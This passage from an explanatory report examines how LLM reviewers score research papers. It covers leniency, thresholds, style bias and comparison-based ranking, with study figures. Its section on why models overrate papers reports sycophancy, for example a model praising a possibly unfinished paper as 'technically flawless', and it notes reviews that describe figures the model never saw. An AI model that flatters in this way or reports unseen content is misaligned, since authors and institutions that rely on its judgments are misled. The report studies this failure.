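A narrow range does little harm if the scores still separate good papers from bad ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found that human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones on average, while GPT-5 scored them 0.87 points higher. But GPT-5's scores also had a smaller standard deviation (1.0 against 1.9), so relative to that spread it separated the two groups about as well as people did, by 0.87 standard deviations against 0.81. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ones. A higher threshold would therefore remove most of the harm from its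 leniency.

The Llama and Qwen models in that study barely separated accepted papers from rejected ones, and Alharbi's two models separated clear accepts from clear rejects by at most 0.2 points. A higher threshold would make these models reject more papers, but the added rejections would depend little on which papers deserved them.

### The same balanced accuracy with opposite errors

In *All Accept, No Reject* (Verma and Landrum, 2026), six OpenAI models reviewed 137 computational linguistics manuscripts that had a human acceptance rate of about 67%. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini were very lenient, each accepting more than 98%, but o3 and GPT-5 came close to the human rate.

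Verma and Landrum report that all six models still did extremely badly on accuracy, precision and recall. A model that accepts 98% of papers must accept nearly all the good ones, so their recall figure presumably averages over both accept and reject decisions. For comparison, an evaluator that accepted a random 67% of the manuscripts would agree with the human decisions on about 56% of them, and one that accepted every manuscript would agree on 67%.

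The AI Scientist is a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe its Automated Reviewer, which writes five reviews of a paper and then a meta-review with a decision. They tested it on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data, and set the results beside the human figures from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment:

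| | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejected papers it accepted | Share of accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Human committee | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

The two rows have the same balanced accuracy and mirror-image errors. An evaluator that rejected everything would have been right on 56% of the 2025 papers, so ICLR must have accepted 44% of them. The Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of that group and 52% of the rest, which implies an overall acceptance rate of

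0.44 × 0.83 + 0.56 × 0.52 = 0.66

It therefore accepted about 66% of papers where the conference accepted 44%.

The two-curve model from the 1,000-paper example shows that a difference in threshold alone can produce this pattern, even when the papers are ranked in the same order. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1, around a mean of 0 for rejected papers and 0.90 for accepted papers. A threshold of −0.05 then gives the Automated Reviewer's error rates, and a threshold of 0.95 gives the human committee's.

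Under these assumptions, the operator could raise the AI's threshold to about 0.56, where it would accept 44% of the papers. It would wrongly accept 29% of rejected papers, down from 52%, but wrongly reject 37% of accepted ones, up from 17%. Accuracy would improve only modestly, from 63% to 68%, because the AI ranks the papers only moderately well.

The human figures come from different papers, submitted to a conference that accepted under a quarter of submissions. A committee that selective could not wrongly accept 52% of the papers that deserve rejection. The difference in errors thus mostly reflects how many papers each side accepted, and isn't evidence that people review more carefully than AI. At a conference that accepts a quarter of submissions, the Automated Reviewer's error rates would lead it to accept about 60%, and people would have accepted only about a third of those.

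Whether this leniency matters depends on how the scores are used. Yamada and colleagues compared papers that the AI Scientist wrote with different underlying models, and uniform leniency wouldn't affect that comparison. They also report that papers from recent models approach borderline quality for conference workshops, and that claim does depend on where the threshold is. In a small check of the claim, human reviewers scored one of three AI-written papers high enough to get into a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions.

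### Models from late 2026

Newer versions have replaced most of these models. Guo's audit covers twenty models released from February to November 2026. It used ICLR 2027's four-point form, on which a 3 or 4 favours acceptance. The prompt said that most submissions aren't accepted and told the model not to inflate or deflate its scores.

| Reviewer | Share of ratings favouring acceptance |
|---|---|
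| Human reviewers | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% each |
| Eight OpenAI models | 0 to 29% |

Each figure is based on at most 24 papers, but the largest changes also appear in bigger random samples. The share favouring acceptance fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 (183 papers) and by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen (60 papers).

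Leniency is therefore no longer a general trait of leading models. The prompt's warning about inflated scores doesn't explain the change. When Guo removed the warning, the share rose to 21% for Opus 5.5 and 29% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, still no higher than the human share. For open-weight models, the evidence of leniency comes mainly from older versions, and newer ones may be less lenient too.

Some models now look too strict. Guo also had them review papers that had won awards at major conferences, leaving out any that a model recognized. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of 20 such papers, GPT-6 Astra to 18 of 20, and Opus 5.5 to 7 of 12. Awards depend partly on luck, but it's hard to believe that most of these papers deserved rejection.

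Scores for finance and accounting papers changed similarly between an older and a newer model. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* found that GPT-5 scored correctness lower than GPT-4o did on every paper, by an average of 1.74 points in finance and 2.28 in accounting. GPT-5's overall score was 3.46 points lower in accounting but unchanged in finance, so the effect of replacing a model can depend on the field.

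The same model can also look lenient in one study and not in the next. Opus 4.6 scored rejected papers and posters much as people did in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study, yet favoured accepting 82% of papers in Guo's. Gemini 3.1 Pro overrated every group in the first of these studies but was close to human reviewers in a third. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a full review process, with three reviewers per paper, a reply from the authors, a second round of scores and a meta-review. They ran it on 100 human-written papers, 41 of which ICLR had accepted:

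| Reviewer | Mean score | Papers accepted (average of 6 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 5.41 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 49 |

The studies used different papers, prompts and scales, and the scale alone can matter a lot. On a four-point form, a paper that a model would rate slightly above average must get either a 2 or a 3, which decides whether it falls above or below the threshold. An institution should therefore measure the leniency of the whole set-up it plans to use, since a published figure for the same model may not apply.

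### Why models overrate papers

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can favour pleasing answers over correct ones. The resulting tendency to flatter, called sycophancy, is an obvious possible cause of lenient reviews. Bianchi and colleagues found examples at Agents4Science, especially from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human expert suspected that the paper's experiments were unfinished or that it included only the good results.

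In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues paired each paper whose main contribution was to expose a failure, risk or limitation of AI models with a paper that proposed a new method and had the same human score. All three AI reviewers scored the papers about limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. The researchers speculate that training models towards positive responses caused the gap, but they didn't test this. A proper test would compare a model's reviews before and after that stage of training.

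Verma and Landrum looked for an explanation in the models' values by giving all six a standard psychological questionnaire. The models' answers all emphasized concern for others and openness to change over tradition, security and personal success. Verma and Landrum argue that these values fit peer review badly. But o3 and GPT-5 had the same profile and accepted far fewer papers than the other four, so the profile doesn't explain why some models are much more lenient than others.

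GPT-4o's behaviour as an area chair also counts against a simple tendency to please. Sharma and colleagues gave it the human reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and had it decide which to accept. It accepted 44, all of them among the 107 the conference had accepted. As a reviewer, the same model had overrated papers by more than a point and a half, but it was much too strict when it decided from other people's reviews. One possible explanation is that it follows whatever it reads, since authors present their own work as favourably as they can, while reviews are full of complaints.

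Guo's experiments fit this idea because they show that a model's rating depends heavily on the critique it has written. Guo removed all scores and recommendations from reviews by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, then had each model rate both sets of critiques. Replacing an Opus 4.6 critique with an Opus 5.5 critique of the same paper lowered the share of ratings favouring acceptance by 35 points. The drop was the same when a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did the rating. It was still 24 points after Guo had the critiques rewritten to remove evaluative language but keep the technical points.

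In their rewritten form, the Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample of these against the papers and found support in the text for 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. So Opus 5.5 is stricter partly because it finds more weaknesses that are actually there. Those weaknesses aren't necessarily a reason to reject a paper, since good papers have minor flaws too. This may be why award winners do so badly.

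By contrast, Alharbi's two models caught only 12.1% of 145 errors planted in the papers, and a reviewer that misses errors has little reason to mark a paper down. When given the figures as well as the text, the models caught fewer errors and gave higher scores, with Qwen2.5-VL's rising by 0.5 to 0.9 points. About half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the model had not received.

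Missed flaws are the better-supported explanation, then, although sycophancy could be one reason why a model doesn't look for flaws or mention them.

Leniency has a larger effect when a reviewer's scores bunch on a few numbers. Opus 4.6 gave 18 of 22 papers a 3 in Guo's main sample, and Opus 5.5 gave 21 of 24 a 2. A one-point change in the most common score therefore moved most of the papers across the acceptance threshold. Bunching can just as easily make a reviewer harsh, if the most common score falls below the threshold. It also makes it hard to match a target acceptance rate, because no threshold on the four-point scale would have made either model accept about 30% of the papers.

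### AI-like and confident prose

Some models may also reward papers that read like their own output. In *LLM-REVal*, an AI system wrote a paper on the same topic as each of the 100 human-written ones, and all three AI reviewers gave the AI-written papers higher average scores:

| Reviewer | Mean score, human-written | Mean score, AI-written | Accepted, human-written | Accepted, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
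| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The score gaps are small, but DeepSeek's gap of 0.17 points came with an increase of 22 percentage points in acceptance, evidently because many papers scored close to the threshold of 6.

Higher scores would be fair if the AI-written papers were better. But those papers contained no real experiments, since the system predicted its results, and Li, Gu and colleagues capped any claimed improvement at the size of the one in the matching human paper. The team also had people with graduate training in computer science judge 15 of the pairs without knowing who wrote which paper. These judges preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%. However, the team chose the 15 pairs on which the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI paper, which will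 include the reviewers' worst mistakes. The result therefore shows that such mistakes happen, but not how common they are.

Polishing papers with an LLM gives cleaner evidence of what shifts scores, because the research stays the same. The average score of human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after an LLM rewrote 40% of the text. Authors can exploit this by revising papers to suit AI reviewers.

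Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested style more directly. They told Claude Opus 5 to rewrite each of their 504 ICLR papers to sound more or less confident, and separately to have features of native or non-native English, without changing the science. Six AI reviewers then scored the versions. Confident wording affected scores strongly and consistently, while the score differences between native and non-native writing were much smaller and varied by model.

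This may be more a penalty for hedging than a reward for confidence. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8, and the unconfident versions 13.6, so the unconfident versions were much further from normal academic writing. The rewording may also have changed the scientific claims. The claim that a method "appears to" work is weaker than the claim that it works, and a reviewer could reasonably value a paper less for it. Using automated checks, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found high factual consistency with the originals, though it was lowest for the unconfident versions.

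Style can't explain most of the leniency in older models. In *LLM-REVal*, it shifted scores by a third of a point or less, whereas those models overrated papers, including human-written ones, by one to four points. Style matters more for fairness between authors, because it changes how their papers rank.

### Human reviewers who use AI

People who use AI to write reviews are also more lenient towards weak papers, but much less so than models reviewing alone. Sharma and colleagues used word frequencies to identify reviews and papers with substantial AI-assisted text at ICLR 2024 and 2025. They found 10,945 papers with at least one AI-assisted review and one ordinary review. Papers without much AI-assisted text scored 0.24 points higher on average in AI-assisted reviews than in ordinary ones. The gap was 0.4 to 0.5 points on papers that a separate human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, and it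 disappeared on strong papers.

Sharma and colleagues found no clear evidence that AI-assisted reviews especially favour AI-assisted papers. When they compared reviews of the same paper, the bonus from AI-assisted reviews was 0.10 points larger for AI-assisted papers than for others, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 0.38 points across all papers, but AI-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions, where AI-assisted reviews are more generous to everyone. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest quality group and 2.2% of the highest.

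Reviewers evidently don't just copy the model's score, or the gap would be closer to the 1.62 points by which GPT-4o overrated papers on its own. They may correct the score, or form their own view and use AI only for the writing. The gap may not come from AI at all, since reviewers who use AI could be busier or less willing to write a harsh review.

ICML's randomized trial in 2026 avoids that problem, and it found almost no difference in scores between reviewers who were allowed to use LLMs and those who were not. The two results are still compatible. A gap of 0.24 on a scale from 1 to 10 is equivalent to about 0.13 on ICML's scale from 1 to 6. Detector results suggest that actual AI use differed by only about 15 percentage points between the two policies. If AI use added 0.13 points, the trial would have shown a difference of about 0.02, well within its margin of error.

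### What prompts and examples change

For *Gen-Review* (2025), Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues generated 81,850 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2025, using a PDF service that relied on GPT-4o. Their three prompts differed only in whether they included the word "positive", "negative" or neither. Only 35 of the about 27,000 reviews from the neutral prompt gave a score below the acceptance threshold, and the most common score was 8, a clear accept. Every scored review from the "negative" prompt recommended rejection, usually with a 4, while nearly all from the "positive" prompt gave an 8 or a 9.

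GPT-4o's reviews under the neutral prompt are more revealing than the negative reviews it was told to write. The neutral prompt left the decision to GPT-4o, and it recommended almost everything. It can argue for rejection when asked, so this leniency doesn't come from an inability to criticize.

Examples and stricter wording have subtler effects. For every possible score, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a reference paper from the same conference to which all the human reviewers had given that score. The model was to award a score only if the new paper was at least as good as the reference. The team also tried the prompt without references, and a version that told the model to act as the most critical reviewer on a top committee and assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed. These are the results for ICLR 2023 papers:

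| GPT-5-mini's score | No references | With references | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| 6 | 31% | 32% | 73% |
| 8 | 66% | 50% | 7% |
| Mean | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Share scoring 6 or more | 97% | 82% | 80% |

The strict prompt lowered the mean score by a full point compared with the reference papers, but it mostly turned 8s into 6s. The stricter wording would hardly change how many papers a conference accepted at a cutoff of 6, but at a cutoff of 8 it would reduce the share accepted from 50% to 7%. Under any of the three prompts, no cutoff would accept about a quarter of the papers, so an operator who looked only at the mean could wrongly think the problem was solved.

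The reference papers improved decisions more at the lower cutoff, but GPT-5-mini still gave 479 of the 500 rejected papers in the ICLR sample a score of at least 5, the cutoff Zhu and colleagues used for acceptance. That cutoff is itself generous, because they set it low enough for at least 95% of the posters to pass on human scores.

Some models respond much less than others to changes in the prompt. When Guo replaced the long default instructions in the software that runs Claude with a single line, the share of papers that Opus 4.6 favoured accepting fell to 57%, while all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings stayed the same. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues reworded their review instructions, every effect of writing style kept its direction and significance. Alharbi added a sentence telling the models to check claims against the results, tables and figures, and the share of planted errors they caught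 rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. Telling a model to look for particular problems has an advantage over telling it to be strict in general, because it can improve the evidence behind a score as well as lower the score.

A prompt that works for one model may not work for another. The three AI reviewers at Agents4Science used the same tuned prompt, but their average scores differed by nearly two points. The reviewing guidelines described what each score meant, but the models applied those descriptions differently.

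A strict prompt can be unclear about its own standard. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) includes a prompt for an LLM that screens job applicants. The prompt says that the company receives over 200 applications and can interview only 10 people, less than 5% of applicants. It then tells the LLM to accept candidates in roughly "the top 10% of IT professionals", a different percentage of a different group. Like the models that Guo asked for a top 30%, the LLM has to guess where either cutoff falls.

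Greater selectivity can also magnify the effect of an existing bias. Suppose a model's scores for one group of applicants are a tenth of a standard deviation too high. If the employer accepts 50% of the other applicants, it accepts 54% of the favoured group, or 1.08 times the rate. If it accepts only 10% of the others, it accepts 11.9% of the favoured group, or 1.19 times the rate. Raising the threshold is enough to cause this. A stricter prompt can also change how the model ranks applicants, and so change the bias itself.

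The direction of such a bias is hard to predict. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each model on more than 24,000 paired job postings and found that an older model favoured white applicants, while models from 2024 onwards either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while the newer models favoured women or neither sex. An employer that wants a stricter screener can check whether the added instruction changes these gaps by submitting matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, with and without the instruction in its prompt.

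## Ranking items against each other instead of scoring them

In absolute scoring, an AI reviewer gives each paper a number on a fixed scale, one paper at a time. AI reviewers often give most papers the same two or three scores, and how high those scores are depends on the model and the prompt. An institution can avoid the scale by using comparative scoring, which means asking a model which of two papers is better, repeating the question for many pairs, and turning the answers into a ranking.

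Comparing items seems easier than scoring them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of AI judges that compare AI systems, concludes that asking which of two answers is better works far better than asking for a score. In peer review, comparison looks much better than scoring when both use the same fixed threshold, but most of that advantage disappears when each has a suitable threshold.

### From wins to strengths

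The standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalized it in 1952. Each paper has a strength u, and the chance that one paper beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

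Two papers of equal strength each win half the time. A paper whose strength is 1 point higher than its opponent's wins 73% of the time, and one whose strength is 2 points higher wins 88%.

The analyst can't observe the strengths directly and instead estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable. In practice, a computer adjusts them until the sum of ln P(winner beats loser) over all comparisons is as large as possible.

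Suppose a model compares papers A and B ten times and prefers A seven times, then compares B and C ten times and prefers B six times. The best estimate of A's lead over B is ln(7/3) = 0.85, and the best estimate of B's lead over C is ln(6/4) = 0.41. A's lead over C is then ln(7/3 × 6/4) = 1.25, so the model should prefer A to C 78% of the time, although it has never compared them.

Indirect evidence makes the method practical. A conference with 7,000 papers has about 24.5 million possible pairs, but comparing a small fraction of them can be enough, as long as a chain of comparisons links every paper to every other.

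Now suppose the model also compares A with C ten times and prefers A only six times. No set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so maximum likelihood finds a compromise:

| Pair | Observed wins for the first paper | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 63% |
| A against C | 60% | 67% |
| B against C | 60% | 53% |

Under the fitted chances, each paper's expected wins equal its actual wins, which were 13 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C.

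### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale. They change after every comparison instead of waiting for all the results:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. K, often 32, sets the size of each step. If paper A has a rating of 1,500 and paper B has 1,600, A's expected result is 0.36. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points and B loses the same number, which leaves them at 1,520.5 and 1,579.5. If B wins, it gains only 11.5 points and A loses 11.5, because B was the favourite.

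Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, translate rating gaps into chances of winning. An item rated 100 points above another has about a 64% chance of winning a comparison between them, and an item rated 200 points above has about a 76% chance.

Elo updates ratings after each result, so the order of the results affects the final ratings. Suppose two papers start at 1,000 and each beats the other once. The paper that won first finishes at 998.5 and the other at 1,001.5, even though their records are identical. A Bradley–Terry fit would rate them equal. Braun and Forell reduce this order effect by replaying the same results in many different orders and averaging the ratings.

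### What a ranking leaves open

Adding the same constant c to every strength changes no prediction, because the constant cancels:

(u_A + c) − (u_B + c) = u_A − u_B

If every paper at a conference were better by the same amount, every comparison would therefore come out as before, and the ranking would be the same in a good year as in a bad one. Fang and colleagues describe two conventions for fixing the constant, either making the strengths sum to zero or setting one chosen item's strength to zero. Neither adds information about quality. Elo has the same limitation, because each comparison raises one paper's rating by as much as it lowers the other's, so the average never changes.

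A ranking only puts items in order, so the cutoff has to be set another way. A conference with 250 places can accept the top 250, or it can match a base rate, as exam authorities do when they fit teachers' rankings of pupils to past grades. Neither a fixed number of places nor a base rate from earlier years lets the number of acceptances rise when the pool improves.

Adding anchor items to the comparisons lets a ranking reflect the quality of the whole batch. Suppose a conference includes an older paper that experts agree was exactly borderline and sets its strength to zero. A new paper with a strength of 0.4 would beat this anchor about 60% of the time, and the conference accepts every paper with a strength of zero or more. If this year's papers are better, more of them will beat the anchor and be accepted. The conference would need several anchors, and the model shouldn't recognize any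 of them from its training.

### Choosing ICLR papers by comparison

The best-known test of comparison in peer review is by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*. They had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, compare random pairs of the 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The prompt told the model to act as an area chair who could select only one of the two. The team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to about three million comparisons, accepted as many papers from the top as ICLR had, and counted citations:

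| How papers were chosen | Average citations |
|---|---|
| AI ranking | 20.0 |
| Human decisions | 19.4 |
| AI ranking, with each research area's share set to match human decisions | 19.0 |
| AI ratings | 11.4 |
| At random | 8.6 |

The small AI model's ranking matched the human decisions even though papers accepted by ICLR had an advantage, since presenting at the conference brings readers and citations.

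The comparison with AI ratings is less fair. Three AI reviewers assessed each paper and a fourth call combined their reviews into one rating, which took about 29,000 calls across all papers. The ranking used roughly a hundred times as many calls, and the model read each paper about 840 times. Most of the ratings were 6 or 7, which left large groups of papers tied. The experiment shows that a large number of comparisons beats a few coarse ratings, but not that comparing papers works better than rating them with the same amount of compute.

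The cost was still only about $1,350, or 19 cents per paper. Citations rose steadily up to about 100,000 comparisons and more slowly after that, so a conference could get much of the benefit for far less.

The AI ranking accepted 41% of the papers that people had accepted. Zhang and colleagues consider this roughly on par with the two NeurIPS 2021 committees, which agreed on about half of their accepted papers. But ICLR accepted 31% of submissions, so a random selection would have matched 31% of its accepted papers, compared with only about 23% at NeurIPS. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.14 between the AI ranking and ICLR and about 0.34 between the NeurIPS committees. The AI chose rather different papers from the ones people chose, but they collected as many citations.

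Some of those differences are worrying. Acceptance rates by research area diverged sharply:

| Research area | Human acceptance rate | AI ranking's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning theory | 50% | 12% |
| Optimization | 31% | 12% |
| Societal considerations | 30% | 51% |
| Robotics | 32% | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model ranks practical work higher either because so much of its training text is practical or because it can't follow difficult mathematics. Qin and colleagues found that models also underrated learning theory when they scored papers one at a time, so comparison isn't the cause. Comparing papers removes the problem of the scale but not the model's biases. A conference could fix each area's share in advance, as in the third row of the citation table, where this lowered citations by about one per paper.

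The top-ranked papers were also closer in topic to other submissions, as measured by the distance between numerical representations of their abstracts. The model may undervalue unusual topics, although an unusual topic isn't a merit in itself.

Prestigious institutions also did better with the AI than with human reviewers. Ten institutions produced 37.2% of the AI's top-tier papers at ICLR 2024, while the top ten under human review produced 26.7%. For ICLR 2023, the figures were 43.8% and 27.0%. The prompt didn't include authors' names, so the model was probably responding to traits that correlate with prestige, such as fashionable topics, expensive experiments or polished writing.

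### Scoring and comparing the same papers

A fairer comparison needs the same model, the same papers and a suitable threshold for each method. Huang and Zhou (2026) ran one in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, using GPT-4o mini on submissions to ICLR 2025. They began with 232 papers, chosen to cover the full range of human scores, and tried five methods. In the results below, the model read only titles and abstracts.

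| Method | What the model does | Rank correlation with human scores | Mean AI score minus mean human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Scores one paper from 1 to 10 | 0.422 | 2.13 |
| Anchor | Does the same after seeing three similar papers with their human scores | 0.369 | 2.51 |
| Group | Scores five papers together | 0.388 | 1.98 |
| Elo | Compares random pairs, with about ten comparisons per paper | 0.410 | 0.67 |
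| Swiss | Compares papers with similar records over eight rounds, as in a chess tournament | 0.080 | 0.04 |

Direct scoring and Elo ordered the papers about equally well. Huang and Zhou then treated a score of 6 or more as an acceptance, for humans and AI alike. Reject recall, the share of papers with human scores below 6 that the AI also rejected, was 4.3% for direct scoring and 66.4% for Elo. Kappa was 0.034 for direct scoring and 0.267 for Elo.

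Elo seems to win easily, but the reason lies in how its ratings became scores out of ten:

score = 1 + 9 × (rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

Ranking always gives the weakest paper in the pool a 1 and the strongest a 10, with most of the others in the middle. A threshold of 6 will therefore usually reject many papers, even if every paper in the pool is excellent. Direct scoring put 97% of the papers between 6 and 8, so the same threshold rejected almost none of them.

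To separate how well a method orders papers from where it places them on the scoring scale, Huang and Zhou repeated three of the methods on all 11,513 submissions with human scores. They measured decisions on the 8,655 papers that authors hadn't withdrawn, of which 59.5% had an average human score below 6. They tested each method first with the fixed threshold of 6 and then with a threshold that rejected as close as possible to 59.5% of papers.

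| Method | Calls per paper | Reject recall at 6 | Kappa at 6 | Kappa at the matched rate | Accuracy at the matched rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (average of three runs) | 3 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.112 | 57.7% |
| Elo | 12.5 | 61.4% | 0.076 | 0.079 | 55.6% |
| Swiss | 7 | 80.6% | 0.061 | 0.078 | 55.6% |
| Reject every paper | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |

Raising the threshold for direct scoring from 6 to 7.67 moved it from last place to first, with about a quarter as many calls as Elo. Its lead over Elo is small but unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa is 0.006 to 0.058).

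Direct scoring also did better than Elo when both used the same number of calls. On the smaller sample, where Elo used five calls per paper, averaging five direct scores gave a rank correlation of 0.482, compared with 0.410 for Elo. At the matched rate, kappa was 0.296 for the averaged scores and 0.225 for Elo. At the fixed threshold of 6, however, direct scoring's kappa stayed at about 0.05 even with averaging, because nearly all the scores were still above the threshold.

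GPT-4o mini was still not a good reviewer, since every method was less accurate than rejecting every paper at both thresholds. When Huang and Zhou used ICLR's actual decisions instead of the human scores, direct scoring beat rejecting every paper by 0.3 percentage points. For comparison, one human reviewer's scores had a kappa of 0.341 with the average of the other reviewers' scores.

Kappa was much lower in the full pool because most papers there were close calls. Human scores in the full pool had a standard deviation of 1.16, with 61% of papers scoring between 5 and 7, compared with a standard deviation of 2.16 in the smaller sample, where many papers were obviously good or bad. An institution should test an evaluator on a sample that resembles its real submissions, because a sample full of easy cases will make the evaluator look better than it is.

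The Swiss tournament was also handicapped by tied scores, which comparative methods don't automatically avoid. After 14 rounds, a paper's score from wins, ties and losses could take at most 29 values, and only 23 occurred. The matched threshold fell inside a group of 1,819 papers with the same score, so their order was arbitrary.

The anchor method's failure is a warning for anyone who plans to set a threshold with older papers. Huang and Zhou picked anchors on which all reviewers had agreed. These mostly had middling scores and none scored above 8, so the three anchors the model saw covered little of the scale. Anchors near the threshold suit a yes-or-no decision, but scoring from 1 to 10 requires examples from across the range.

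The study is a limited guide to current systems because GPT-4o mini is old and small, and abstracts omit most of what a reviewer should check. Elo had almost no correlation with human scores when Huang and Zhou used Llama 3.3-70B or GPT-oss-120B, and no method was best for all three models. A Bradley–Terry fit, which doesn't depend on the order of the results, could have improved the Elo ratings. More comparisons would probably not have helped much, since going from 15 to 25 per paper raised the correlation only from 0.132 to 0.142.

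Setting the matched threshold also required knowing the true share of weak papers, which a conference wouldn't know in advance. A ranking needs outside information too, so this doesn't favour direct scoring.

### Scoring papers in groups

Group scoring sits between the two approaches. The model sees five papers and gives each a score from 1 to 10, so the output looks absolute, but it can compare the papers as it scores them. In Huang and Zhou's study, this spread the scores out, with 68% of papers falling between 6 and 8, compared with 97% for direct scoring.

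A drawback of ranking is that a paper's score depends on the other papers in its group. The first version of the experiment accidentally grouped papers of similar quality. One paper that all three human reviewers had given a 1 was grouped with four other very weak papers and received a 7. In three later runs with random groups, it received 5, 4 and 5. Random grouping roughly doubled the rank correlation with human scores, from 0.155 to about 0.3 in individual runs.

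Papers that appeared earlier in the prompt also got higher scores, even after the researchers shuffled them. Group scores therefore aren't pool-independent, so a group score of 7 can't serve as a fixed standard. An institution could reduce the problem by scoring each paper several times, in different groups and positions, and averaging the results.

Group scoring did have one surprising success. Huang and Zhou collected citation counts for 126 of the papers and calculated how strongly each set of scores was associated with them:

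| Scores | Rank correlation with citations | After accounting for human scores | Among accepted papers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.568 | – | 0.430 |
| Group | 0.380 | 0.304 | 0.330 |
| Elo | 0.308 | 0.140 | 0.101 |
| Direct | 0.238 | 0.090 | 0.084 |

Human scores predicted citations best. Group scores were the only AI scores that clearly improved on predictions from human scores alone, and the only ones that clearly distinguished more-cited from less-cited papers within the accepted pool. Perhaps seeing several papers together helps a model identify which ideas are likely to attract interest. But the sample is only 126 papers from one conference, and it excludes papers that lack a digital identifier or have no citations. The finding needs a larger test before anyone builds a system on it.

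The human lead here seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that papers chosen by AI and by humans were cited equally. The two studies covered different years and used different measures, and Zhang's team gave the model the main text and many more comparisons. Incomplete citation data can also mislead. Huang and Zhou first found that Elo and human scores predicted citations about equally well, but their source had missed most citations of recent papers. With more complete data, the human scores predicted citations much better than Elo did.

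### When reviewers use different scales

Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that scores contain useful information beyond the ranking, even when nobody knows anything about the reviewers' scales. This contradicts the classic argument for rankings, which comes from human reviewing. According to that argument, only the order in which each reviewer puts papers seems trustworthy, because one reviewer's 7 may be another's 4.

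The simplest case has two papers and two reviewers. Each reviewer reads one paper, chosen at random, and gives it a score. Neither reviewer has compared the papers, so there is no ranking to use. A method that ignores the scores can only guess which paper is better, and it will be right half the time.

Choosing the paper with the higher score may be no better than guessing. Suppose paper A deserves a 7 and paper B a 5. Reviewer 1 gives papers the scores they deserve, while reviewer 2 adds 3 points. If reviewer 1 reads A and reviewer 2 reads B, the scores are 7 and 8, and B wins. If they swap, the scores are 10 and 5, and A wins. Since the two assignments are equally likely, this rule is right half the time. Wang and Shah proved that no fixed rule can beat guessing for every pair of scales.

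A rule with some randomness can. It chooses the paper with the higher score with probability

½ × (1 + d / (1 + d))

where d is the gap between the two scores. A wide gap makes the rule more confident, but it never becomes certain.

| Assignment | A's score | B's score | Gap | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 reads A, reviewer 2 reads B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 25% |
| Reviewer 2 reads A, reviewer 1 reads B | 10 | 5 | 5 | 92% |

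The rule correctly chooses A 58% of the time on average. It works because the gap between the scores is wider when the better paper scores higher than when the worse one does. Generosity and quality both widen the gap when the generous reviewer reads the better paper, but they partly cancel out when that reviewer reads the worse one.

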